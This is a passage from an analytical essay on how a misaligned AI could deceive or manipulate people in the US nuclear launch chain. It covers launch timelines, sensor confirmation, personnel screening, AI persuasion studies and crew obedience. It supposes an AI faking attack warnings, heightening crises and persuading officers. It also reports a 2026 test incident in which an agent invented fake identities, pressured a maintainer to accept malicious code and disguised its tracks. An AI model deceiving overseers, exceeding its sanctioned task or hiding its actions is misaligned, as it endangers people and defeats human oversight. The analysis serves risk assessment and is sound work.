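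**Consultation duties.** A duty to inform people does not add anyone a deceiver must convince, since the president can listen to them and still order a launch. A 2022 bill by Representative Elissa Slotkin would have required the secretary of defense to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order if war had not been declared. ProPublica's *H.R.8902* (2022) records that the bill went to committee the day she introduced it and got no further. Notification might still help by accident if it delayed the launch long enough for somebody to discover the truth. The promises to consult allies "if time permits" are even weaker, because a convincing false alarm leaves no time to consult them.

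### Whether a president would obey

Lawyers disagree about where sole authority comes from. The Congressional Research Service calls it inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief, which would leave Congress little room to limit it. Knight-Boyle describes it as largely a policy tradition that people defend on constitutional grounds. She writes that a president could also change the procedure himself, but his successor could change it back, and she expects no president to give up any of his own power.

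Congress has done little to limit sole authority, although a poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation found 61 per cent of Americans uncomfortable with it. *How to Get Mad King Trump's Tiny Fingers Off the Nuclear Button*, a 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, reports that the 2025 version of the Markey-Lieu bill had only 26 co-sponsors in the House and 7 in the Senate, and that no committee had held a hearing on it. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, Dumbacher thinks limits on a first strike are more achievable than limits on retaliation, though she sees little chance that the present bills will pass. She adds that allies under American protection want the United States to remain willing to use nuclear weapons against an enemy that inflicts extreme damage on them.

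The Iran war has also raised the question of whether a law would bind the president at all. Congress passed a resolution in 2026 ordering Trump to end hostilities, but Common Dreams notes that no war powers resolution has ever stopped a military action. In July the Senate rejected another attempt to limit the war, soon after the House had adopted a separate measure (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance latest attempt to limit Trump's Iran war powers*, 2026). That month Finucane and Bridgeman accused Trump of defying Congress (*How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One*, 2026). According to Anderson, the Democrats' victory in the November elections has not created a straightforward way to end the war (*Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, 2026).

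War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* argues that Congress can't legally enforce its statutes on a disobedient executive and has to rely on appropriations, oversight and impeachment. All of these take far longer than a launch. But Sirota argues that the Markey-Lieu bill would also give military leaders grounds to reject a first-strike order that came without proof of authorisation. An officer at the command centre could then ask for proof of the vote, which is much simpler than judging whether the president's intelligence is true.

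This would work only if the president and the officers both recognise the launch as a first strike. If a false warning has convinced them that enemy missiles are on their way, they will think they are retaliating.

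## Launch on warning and the minutes left to decide

A false warning of nuclear attack is most dangerous if the president acts on it before anyone can find the mistake. That could happen under launch on warning, which means launching after sensors report an attack but before the first warhead lands. The president's decision window opens when he learns of the reported attack and closes when he can no longer launch before impact.

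### The timeline of an attack

Leaders have at most the missile's flight time to decide whether to launch on warning. A Russian intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can reach the United States in less than thirty minutes, according to Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation scholar. Blair (2007), the former launch officer, put the flight time of incoming missiles at 12 to 30 minutes. Missiles launched from submarines can have the shortest flights because submarines can fire from much closer.

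Blair also produced the most detailed public timeline of the American response. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), he estimated how many minutes after a hypothetical Russian missile launch each step would happen.

| Minutes | Blair's estimate of what happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the heat of the rocket engines |
| 4 | Warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
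| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers call the president |
| 9–10 | The STRATCOM commander briefs him and recommends a response |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | He gives the order and proves his identity |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon command centre sends the order |
| 20–22 | Launch crews authenticate it and prepare the missiles |
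| 22–27 | American ICBMs leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

By these estimates, the president would have about seven minutes to think after the briefing and would give his order 8 to 13 minutes after the call. He could not take much longer. Blair allows about three minutes for the president to identify himself and the Pentagon to send the order, two for the crews to prepare the missiles, and five for all the missiles to leave their silos. To finish before the first explosion at minute 27, the president would have to decide by about minute 17.

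Other estimates of the window are shorter or measure something else. Experts cited by the Congressional Research Service give the president less than ten minutes, and Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he had six. Lewis estimates 18 to 28 minutes, but he subtracts only the time needed to launch, so his figure includes the time for detection and assessment as well as the decision. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) describes the window only as "a limited number of minutes". Congress ordered the study, the Institute for Defense Analyses carried it out for the Pentagon, and some details are in a classified annex.

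Blair knew the system well, but nobody has timed the response to a real attack. Knight-Boyle gives similar figures partly because she takes several of them from him, so their agreement is weak evidence that the figures are right. The flight times are fairly certain because they depend on physics, but the time needed for the human steps is much less certain. Blair notes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time, both in exercises and in real situations.

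If a missile from a nearby submarine landed after 12 minutes, it would arrive about two minutes after the briefing ended in Blair's timeline, leaving too little time to send an order and launch. Blair thinks stealthy cruise missiles from submarines off the coast would probably not be detected at all. Chambers and colleagues worry most about an attack aimed at the national leadership. They add that a president who feared that he might not survive, or that his communications might fail, could feel pressure to order a strike while he still could. A forger could therefore create this pressure by making the president fear for his own life, without inventing a threat to the country's missiles.

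### Whether the president has to hurry

Officials often say "launch under attack" instead of launch on warning. According to the National Security Archive (2019), the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two identically during the Cold War, as a launch between the detection of an attack and the arrival of the first warhead. In Blair's account, Strategic Air Command used "launch under attack" for a slower response, in which commanders acting on pre-delegated authority would wait for confirmation of an attack but not for massive destruction.

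American policy allows the president to launch on warning, also called launch under attack, but doesn't require it. According to the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the United States can launch during an attack but "does not rely on a launch-under-attack policy to ensure a credible response". The review states that US forces can absorb a first strike and still retaliate, and that in "the most plausible scenarios" the president would have time for full deliberation. Reagan had taken a similar position in a secret directive, which the National Security Archive has published. It said the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner" but would leave Soviet planners unsure what it would do.

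The case for waiting rests mainly on submarines. Chambers and colleagues judge that submarines on patrol are very hard to find, and that bombers could move to safety with enough warning. ICBMs in silos can't move, so they account for most of the time pressure. If an enemy attacked only a few of them, hundreds would remain and the president would have little reason to hurry. The pressure would be high only if a massive attack seemed likely to destroy most of the silos, which Chambers and colleagues consider extremely unlikely. In Blair's timeline, the submarines don't begin firing until minute 35, after the first Russian warheads have exploded, so a quick decision doesn't help them.

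A witness recalled Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, furiously telling an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure enough would survive an attack. Harold Brown, who became Jimmy Carter's defense secretary in 1977, thought the possibility of a quick launch would discourage an attack on American silos, and launch under attack entered the war plan in the late 1970s. William Odom, an officer on the White House staff, asked for its removal in 1979, arguing that the sensors were "just not good enough" to show that the ICBMs were under attack and that the American missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos".

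Critics of the official position reply that the process may push a president towards a launch even if he is free to wait. Blair, who practised launching on warning about a hundred times as a young officer, described the process as quasi-automatic, a way of "going to war by checklist". In a later article, he compared a president facing an apparent attack to "a conductor on a runaway train". In a passage that Knight-Boyle quotes, former defense secretary William Perry and arms control analyst Tom Collina write that American policy drives the president "invariably toward a decision to launch under attack".

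In their study for the Pentagon, Chambers and colleagues concede part of this. They report that officers have rewritten the scripts for the emergency calls to make them more conversational and "less interrogative", and that training now focuses less on a massive attack. These changes suggest that the old procedure gave a president too little room to think. They also warn against any process that would pressure him to decide. But they conclude that even a president who received a false report of an attack would seldom have a good reason to respond with a massive ICBM strike.

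That conclusion is probably right about what a president should do. Predicting what he would do is harder because, according to the same study, officials have caught every false missile warning before it required a presidential decision. The assurance about "the most plausible scenarios" is also less comforting if someone is fabricating the attack, since a misaligned AI could choose an implausible scenario because it left the least time. However, officers would also find a sudden, massive attack on a quiet day the hardest to believe.

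### Confirmation by two kinds of sensor

Dual phenomenology is the rule that a warning needs support from two kinds of sensor, such as infrared and radar. It helps because the two kinds have different sources of error. Sunlight on a cloud might cause a false alarm in an infrared sensor, but it would not produce a radar echo.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a real attack at any given check is 1 in 10,000. A sensor detects 99% of real attacks, and when there is no attack it gives a false alarm 0.1% of the time. In a million checks there would be 100 real attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 1,000 false alarms. After one alert, the chance of a real attack is therefore 99 in about 1,100, or 9%.

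If a second sensor is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, it will confirm about 98 of the 99 real attacks and only one of the 1,000 false alarms. The chance that an attack reported by both sensors is real then rises to 99%. But if the second sensor repeats the first one's errors half the time, it will confirm about 500 of the false alarms, and the chance is only 16%. An independent second alert multiplies the odds of a real attack by 990, while one that shares half of the first sensor's errors only about doubles them.

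The result also depends on how likely an attack seemed before the alert. If a crisis had raised that probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, a single alert would raise it to 91%. Analysts consider the international situation when they judge a warning, which Chambers and colleagues count as a safeguard. It is one in peacetime, but in a crisis it makes a false alarm more believable. An AI that wanted a false alarm to succeed could therefore improve its chances by making war seem likely, even if it didn't tamper with any sensors.

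Warning systems have produced false alarms before. In November 1979, the American system showed a Soviet attack because someone had loaded a test scenario into it, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, apparently because of sunlight reflected from clouds, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. People caught all three errors, but because the errors were accidental, these cases don't show whether people would catch a false alarm designed to deceive them.

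Both American errors arose in the equipment that processed and displayed the warnings, not in a satellite or radar. A single fault in that equipment can make two good sensors appear to agree on something neither has detected, so it matters that officers also speak to the people at the sensor sites. Chambers and colleagues mention another risk, that a third party might hack the warning system and insert false information. AI could create another shared point of failure, since the Pentagon is exploring software to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data (Agahi, 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*).

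The second sensor may also report too late. Chambers and colleagues say a signal must satisfy the two-sensor rule before officers assess it as a viable threat. But in Blair's timeline, the president gets his call before the radars can detect anything, and his briefing ends just as they begin to. Both accounts could be right if the first call is only provisional. Even so, he might hear a recommendation to launch based on only one kind of sensor. If the radars took until minute 15 to report, he would have about two minutes left to consider their data. In a conventional war, the enemy might already have damaged the satellites or radars, leaving only one kind of sensor for the whole attack.

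### Hypersonic weapons

According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), the usual decision window is roughly 15 to 30 minutes, and a hypersonic weapon reduces it to under ten. The article gives no calculation. The weapons it refers to are boost-glide vehicles, which a rocket carries up and releases to glide and manoeuvre towards their targets.

According to the article, boost-glide weapons are not substantially faster than ICBMs, so they do not arrive much sooner. Their advantage is that they can steer around sensors and get closer before they are detected. But they still need a rocket to launch them, and an infrared satellite should be able to see its engines, so the first alert should come at about the same time as for an ICBM.

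The comparison also mixes two different periods. The 15 to 30 minutes cover both verifying an attack and choosing a response. Against an ordinary ICBM, the president already has less than ten minutes to decide by most estimates. Blair estimates about seven minutes after the briefing. A hypersonic weapon fired from close to the coast could leave only a few minutes in total, but so could an ordinary missile from a submarine.

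Boost-glide vehicles would mainly make it harder to confirm an attack. They fly lower than a ballistic missile for most of the way, so they stay below a ground radar's horizon for longer. Chambers and colleagues warned in 2019 that the warning system might not give timely notice of them, and that the means to track them were many years away. The Pentagon has since planned satellites in low and medium orbits that would track missiles as well as detect launches. Its 2026 budget request included $3.5 billion in ordinary funding for warning and tracking from space, according to the Congressional Research Service. Until such satellites work, a president might have to decide based on the infrared alert alone. In the illustrative calculation, the chance that an attack is real is 9% with only that alert and 99% once it is confirmed.

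Early-warning teams probably also couldn't predict where a glide vehicle was going. Knight-Boyle thinks it would be rational to wait and see where it lands, but that a leader in a crisis might assume the worst. So the claim that hypersonic weapons cut the window to under ten minutes is misleading for an attack from Russian territory, though they could leave the president with less information when he has to decide.

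### What anyone can check in time

The warning officers can check the most, but they may not finish in time. They can compare satellite data with radar data, call the sensor sites, look for a test scenario or a faulty component, and ask whether anything in the intelligence reports fits an attack. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency pushed the wrong button and sent residents a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. Knight-Boyle recounts that the agency took 38 minutes to correct it by text message. The military confirmed that it had detected no missile, so the mistake did not threaten to cause a launch, but an ICBM would have landed before the correction arrived.

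In seven minutes, the president can ask whether radar has confirmed the attack, how many missiles there are, where they seem to be heading and whether the submarines are safe, but he can't examine the data himself. No one can tell him for certain what the missiles carry, because the sensors can't distinguish a nuclear warhead from a conventional one. Greg Weaver, the former Joint Staff official, told Knight-Boyle that confidence in a warning could be very high but that there was "almost no such thing as absolute certainty".

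The president gets all his answers from people on the same call. If a false report has already convinced them, better questions will help only if they prompt someone to check a separate source. His civilian advisers may not know which questions to ask, since Chambers and colleagues found that most of the people likely to take part had minimal exposure to the process.

More time would help less with judging an enemy's intentions. Chambers and colleagues think the greater danger lies in a war in which the enemy has already used a nuclear weapon. The president might then have hours or days to respond and would know that the explosion was real, but he would still have to judge why the enemy had done it and whether more strikes were coming. Sensors can't measure intentions, and an AI could use the extra time to produce false evidence of them.

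If the president waits, he will know within about half an hour whether missiles were really coming, because they would have landed by then. He can find out long before any crisis that submarines could retaliate after an attack, so he doesn't have to establish that in the few minutes he has to decide. If he waited and the attack were real, the country might lose many of its ICBMs and he might be killed, leaving a successor to decide on the response.

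## Screening nuclear officers, and how far they can be manipulated

The two-person rule only works if at least one of the two people is trustworthy. The United States therefore screens people who work with nuclear weapons, and keeps evaluating them for as long as they hold the job, through its personnel reliability programme. Officials look mainly for illness, addiction, debt and disloyalty. But a deceiver only needs an officer to believe something false, and officers with none of these problems can still be fooled.

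### From clearance to removal

The Department of Defense's manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) puts a "certifying official" in charge of judging each candidate.

The official starts with the candidate's security clearance. People with both access to weapons or codes and the technical knowledge to misuse them hold "critical" positions, which require eligibility for Top Secret information. Guards, drivers and others with access but not the knowledge hold "controlled" positions, which require only Secret. Investigators normally repeat the background check every five years.

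Medical staff then review the candidate's health records and tell the official about anything that might affect reliability. If the records are inadequate, they examine the candidate. The official reads the personnel file and interviews the candidate in person, explaining that people in the programme must report their own problems and those of their colleagues. Candidates must also take drug tests and show that they can learn the job. The official makes what the manual calls an "overall common sense judgment", without a score or pass mark.

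If a background check isn't finished, the official may grant an interim certification, but two people with interim certifications can't form a two-person team.

After certification, the official must observe each person's behaviour often and consistently, and may check medical, police, employment and credit records, including those about life off duty. People in designated command-and-control jobs also face random polygraph tests about espionage. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) describes the same drug tests and polygraphs as current practice.

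An official who has doubts about someone can suspend them immediately, for up to three months at first and a year in total. Permanent removal, or decertification, takes longer and requires written reasons from the official and approval from a more senior reviewing official. Decertification is mandatory for some findings, including drug dealing, severe addiction and any past use of a drug that can cause flashbacks. It is also mandatory if the official loses confidence in the person. That last ground could be useful against manipulation, because an official who noticed that an officer had begun to act strangely would not have to prove why.

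### Who is covered

The programme covers missile and bomber crews, submarine commanders, many maintenance workers, the guards closest to the weapons, and the staff who handle codes and launch messages. It does not cover clerks and cooks without access to weapons. NATO countries whose personnel have access to American weapons must run an equivalent programme. The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* serves the same purpose for people in its own nuclear facilities, and also screens for judgement impaired by mental disorders, alcohol or drugs.

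No elected leader has to go through this screening. The Pentagon's manual classes everybody who controls or uses authenticators as holding a critical position, but it applies only to the department's own organisations and contractors. The president carries the most important authenticator and needs no medical review, drug test or interview to keep it. Members of Congress, who would have to authorise a first strike under the Markey-Lieu bill, don't have to go through these checks either.

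The manual's table of typical positions doesn't mention the intelligence analysts who assess an enemy's intentions, either. The table only gives examples, so some analysts may be in the programme, and they need security clearances in any case. But the weapons and the codes are clearly much better safeguarded than the information on which a president would act.

### The record

Herbert Abrams, a Stanford physician, collected the programme's early figures in *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (1986). In the mid-1970s it covered roughly 120,000 people, and about 5,000 of them, or 4 per cent, lost their certification each year. Drug abuse was the most common reason. These removals show that supervisors caught people whom the first screening had missed or who had become unreliable since, but not how many others went undetected.

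Two later cases suggest how such people can escape notice. In January 2014 the Air Force announced that missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to their monthly proficiency exam. It first implicated 34 officers, but the number soon passed 90, about half of the base's launch crews. Others had known and said nothing. Investigators found the cheating only because they were looking into a separate drug case. The officers cheated mainly to get perfect scores, which they thought they needed for promotion. As far as anyone knows they were healthy and loyal, and they had all passed the screening. But the programme depends on colleagues reporting each other, and at Malmstrom many officers shared a reason not to.

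The Associated Press reported the other case in 2018, a drug ring at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming. The Air Force had disciplined 14 airmen, most of them from the force that guards the missiles, and courts-martial had convicted six of using or distributing LSD. LSD can cause flashbacks, so a single use should have disqualified them. But the military had dropped LSD from its routine drug tests in 2006.

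In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), the nuclear security scholars Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan warn managers not to assume that background checks will solve the problem of threats from people with authorised access, or that colleagues will recognise and report warning signs. One of their examples is the 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Belfast. The vault would open only if two bank officials worked together, so the robbers took hostages from both men's families. No background check would have identified either official as a risk, because neither wanted to rob the bank.

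### What screening leaves for a manipulator

Screening makes some kinds of manipulation harder. An officer with large debts is easier to bribe, and one with a secret is easier to blackmail. The manual tells certifying officials to look for both. An AI that could send money or threats would therefore find fewer targets among screened officers than in an ordinary workplace.

An officer can be deceived even if he has none of these weaknesses. If he receives a false report of an attack on the country from a source he has always trusted, his loyalty and sense of duty would lead him to act on it. The programme selects for both qualities. The manual's criteria include "allegiance to the United States" and "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty", and an officer who lacked them might hesitate longer.

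None of the manual's nine groups of suitability factors concerns how easily a person can be misled, though the manual does require sound judgement, which ought to help an officer spot a deception. The closest factor is vulnerability to "coercion, exploitation", for which the manual's example is blackmail. A polygraph wouldn't help much either, because it is supposed to detect lies and a deceived officer would be saying what he believed.

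The programme probably offers more protection against slow manipulation. If an AI spent months persuading an officer that his commanders were traitors, he might become withdrawn or start saying odd things, and a colleague might report him. If the AI instead deceived him with a single false report during a crisis, nobody would have time to notice a change.

### How persuasive AI is

The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. With support from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, they ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI who argued for it, and then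 rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 or 14 points more than the control conversation did, depending on which experiments one combines. Every group of human persuaders raised it by less than the AI systems did.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
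|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen lay people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

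The AI seems to have won mostly by saying more. It wrote about 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether participants felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were wrong.

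In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

The effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

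### The agent that invented people

In these experiments, researchers told the AI systems to persuade. In July 2026 an AI agent tried to manipulate a stranger without being told to. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes the institute's test of several models' hacking skills on a simulated network. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

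In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it judged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided through "human vigilance" rather than a technical barrier.

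The agent was trying to finish its task, not to hurt anyone, and it may have believed that the people were part of the test. A follow-up paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), weakens that excuse. In simulated repeats of the incident, the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated, and it frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

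It is less clear how common this is. The same investigation found similar results in models from other companies. But *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own analysis, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 per cent of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

The agent did by itself several things that a campaign against an officer would require, such as finding out who could approve something, inventing people to put pressure on him and hiding its tracks when challenged. Yet it failed against one volunteer who looked at the code. A president's sole authority to order a launch relies on one person's judgement. *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that security specialists took the incident as a warning against approval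 processes of that kind.

### From a chat to a launch centre

A missile officer is in some ways better protected than the maintainer. The maintainer could have approved the code alone, but an officer completely convinced by an AI would still lack the unlock code and the cooperation of other crews. A launch message is also very short and either authenticates or doesn't, so a persuader can't use it to make a series of claims.

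It is also much easier to move a stranger 13 points on a policy question, or to get him to give away 21 pence of a bonus he has just received, as the experiments did, than to get a trained officer to break rules he has practised for years and risk prison. The participants had volunteered to chat and risked almost nothing. AI's lead over human persuaders was also somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, and officers know their own procedures well.

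None of this protects an officer whose job is to judge information, such as a warning officer or an analyst. He can help cause a war without breaking a rule, by believing a false report and passing it on, so the evidence that people struggle to tell true claims from false ones is more relevant to him than to a launch crew. He can check other sources, and the maintainer's example suggests that this helps a lot. But the maintainer was in no hurry, and a wrong refusal would have done no harm. If a warning officer dismisses a real attack, the country might lose its missiles.

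AI may lose some of its advantage when it has to speak, because it can't deliver 294 words in a second on a conference call. But at human speed the AI still matched some of the best debaters in the world. None of these experiments tested voice, or the effect of an AI that a person had known and trusted for months.

An AI would have more chance to talk to these officers when they are off duty. An outsider would struggle to hold even one long conversation with a missile crew on duty underground or a submarine crew at sea. Off duty, officers live in ordinary homes and have phones, and some presumably use the same chatbots as everyone else. There is little public information about how often they do, or for what. The manual's rules on computers cover unauthorised access, data and software, but not what an officer reads or whom he confides in. Since the effect of one conversation mostly fades within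 months, an AI would probably have to keep talking to an officer to influence him for long. It is still unknown whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

The crews who are hardest to reach also have the least say in whether to launch. The president and his civilian advisers have much more say, and they spend their days talking to people outside the nuclear forces.

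## Whether launch crews would obey

The officers who turn the keys are the last people who could stop a misinformed launch order. Some might refuse, because they know that a launch could kill millions of people and whoever deceived the president has probably never reached them. But they would first need a reason to think that this order was wrong, when they had trained to carry out every launch order they received.

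### What the message tells a crew

The two officers in a launch centre confirm that an order is authentic by matching its codes with those in their safe. According to Knight-Boyle, they then enter a strike plan's number into the launch computer, which directs the missiles to that plan's targets. The missiles are aimed at the open ocean in peacetime, so the officers can't infer the new targets from the previous settings.

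The launch order doesn't include the president's reasons for giving it. Knight-Boyle writes that officers in an underground bunker would have effectively no context and might not know whether the United States was under attack. They would therefore have no basis for judging whether the order was lawful.

Crews hear the news before a shift, so they would probably know if the country was in a crisis. That knowledge would make a launch order easier to believe, even if a misaligned AI had helped cause the crisis.

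### The duty to refuse

American service members must obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones, but in doubtful cases the law favours obedience. The Manual for Courts-Martial, which sets out the rules for military trials, allows a court to infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and warns that anyone who disobeys it does so at their own peril. The exception is a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. A launch officer sees only a plan number, so he cannot tell from the order whether it is criminal, as a soldier told to shoot prisoners could.

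Under American policy, a nuclear strike is legal if it meets the same tests as any other attack. It must be militarily necessary, distinguish military targets from civilians, and not cause civilian harm out of proportion to its military purpose. Lawyers apply these tests to the strike options in advance. Kehler, the former STRATCOM commander, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017) that if warning showed an attack under way, commanders would be using a "playbook" whose legality others had already checked. But lawyers who approve a response years beforehand can't know whether the attack that prompts it will be real.

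An order based on false information might even be lawful. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of one charge, needlessly devastating northern Norway, because he had honestly believed that Soviet troops were pursuing him. He was mistaken, but the judges assessed his decision by the information he had. By that standard, a president who reasonably believed a false report could order a lawful strike, and the crews would have a duty to carry it out.

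Senior officers are supposed to resolve any legal doubts before a launch order reaches the crews. In *Statement of General C. Robert Kehler* (2017), Kehler wrote that he had shared this duty with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and others. He wrote that crews "must have complete confidence" that their leaders have enforced the highest legal standards. A crew member with that confidence has no reason to look for legal faults in the order.

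### What two generals said they would do

At the same hearing, on 14 November 2017, senators asked Kehler whether he could have disobeyed the president if he had judged a nuclear first strike illegal. He said yes, and added that if he had doubts about an order, he would have said, "I'm not ready to proceed." Senator Ron Johnson asked what would happen then, and Kehler said he didn't know exactly.

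Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, told the committee that if the commander resisted, the president could have the secretary of defense order the commander to go ahead. If the commander still resisted, the president could replace the commander or the secretary, though McKeon thought this would be a "real constitutional crisis".

Senator Todd Young asked what legal standard an officer should use, and whether anyone trained officers to apply it to difficult cases. Kehler said that everyone in uniform, including the nuclear forces, learned the law of armed conflict, but he could not describe the standard from memory.

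Four days later General John Hyten, then the STRATCOM commander, sounded more confident. At the Halifax International Security Forum (2017), he said he would tell the president that an illegal order was illegal. The president would ask what would be legal, and they would work out other options. "It's not that complicated," he said. Hyten did not say what he would do if the president insisted, and a commentary published with the transcript argues that his answer left the same uncertainties as Kehler's.

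Some people trust senior leaders' integrity to make up for these uncertainties. *Worried about POTUS nuclear weapons authorization*, an article on the Air University website, cites officials who left the first Trump administration over disagreements with the president, including the defense secretary, James Mattis. Their resignations are evidence that senior people sometimes put principle before their jobs. But Mattis left after two years, and a commander who resigned during a launch decision might be replaced by someone more willing to obey.

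Both generals described a commander who refuses an order because he recognises that it is illegal. They did not discuss a commander who believes the same false report as the president, or a crew who know too little to judge the order.

### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had flown rescue missions in Vietnam, was training to be a missile officer at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. After a class, he asked his teacher how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. According to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn’t Sane*, he had assumed that some system of checks and balances existed.

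The Air Force removed Hering from the course. He appealed for two years, according to Slate's *An unsung hero of the nuclear age* (2011), and told a board of inquiry that his oath required him to carry out only lawful orders. The Air Force replied that how to recognise a lawful order was beyond his "need to know". Hering said he did need to know, "because I am a human being". The board recommended his discharge, and Hering, who had expected a promotion to lieutenant colonel, became a long-distance lorry driver.

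Hering had asked how to tell a lawful launch order from an unlawful one, but he had not refused to launch. The Air Force could not have given him a useful answer without letting crews act on it, and if crews could refuse an order because the president seemed unfit, some might refuse a justified one. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, told Slate decades later that nobody had answered Hering's question. Crews would face the same problem if a sane president had been deceived, because nothing in the launch order would reveal the deception.

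Cases like Hering's also affect who serves on launch crews. A U.S. Claims Court opinion (1989) about an officer whom the Air Force discharged in 1981 cites a lieutenant colonel's testimony that concerns about using nuclear weapons were common among people in missile training. In *They did what* (2011), an article in the school newspaper The Kirkwood Call, a teacher who had left missile training before finishing recalled that trainees watched classified films of nuclear explosions and then received a form stating that they would launch on a valid presidential order. This is one man's memory, but it fits Hering's experience. If people who voice doubts leave before they qualify, those who remain are probably more willing to launch than the average officer, though some may still have doubts that they have learned not to mention.

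### The quarrel over unlawful orders

In November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress with military or intelligence backgrounds posted a video telling service members, "you can refuse illegal orders". The video did not mention nuclear weapons. At the time, US and allied officials were questioning the legality of American strikes on suspected drug boats. Donald Trump accused the six of sedition "punishable by DEATH" (Military Times, *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Kelly’s punishment for unlawful orders video*, 2026).

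Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth could discipline only one of the lawmakers, Senator Mark Kelly, who as a retired Navy captain was still under the Pentagon's jurisdiction. Hegseth censured him on 5 January 2026 and tried to reduce his retirement rank and pay. The next month a grand jury declined to indict the lawmakers, and on 12 February a federal judge blocked Kelly's punishment, finding that the Pentagon had violated his freedom of speech.

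The government appealed. *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth’s bid to punish Mark Kelly* (Cole, 2026) reports that at the hearing on 7 May, two of the three judges seemed ready to rule against Hegseth. One of them, Nina Pillard, pointed out that the Naval Academy teaches the duty Kelly had described. According to Law&Crime's *Astounded judges force DOJ lawyer to concede that Sen. Kelly never said*, the government's lawyer conceded that Kelly had never told anyone to disobey lawful orders, but argued that Hegseth had inferred an intention to encourage disobedience.

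The dispute did not change the law, since the government did not deny that troops must refuse unlawful orders. But it might have made officers more reluctant to raise the subject. An officer who saw the Pentagon try to demote a senator for restating a standard lesson could reasonably worry that asking Hering's question would hurt his own career. There is no public evidence of this effect on launch crews.

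### How people behave under orders

Nobody has tested whether a crew would launch when it believed the order was real. In his written evidence to the 2017 hearing, Peter Feaver asked whether "button pushers" would launch, given what people now know about the risks of nuclear war. His evidence is reprinted in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019).

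Training makes obedience more likely. Crews rehearse the launch steps until they are routine, and the checklist gives them something to do at each moment and no obvious point at which to stop and think. But a drill can't show how officers would behave if they knew that people would die.

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram tested whether people would obey instructions to hurt someone. An experimenter told volunteers to give another man a stronger electric shock each time the man made a mistake in a memory test. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the highest setting, 450 volts, because the experimenter told them to go on.

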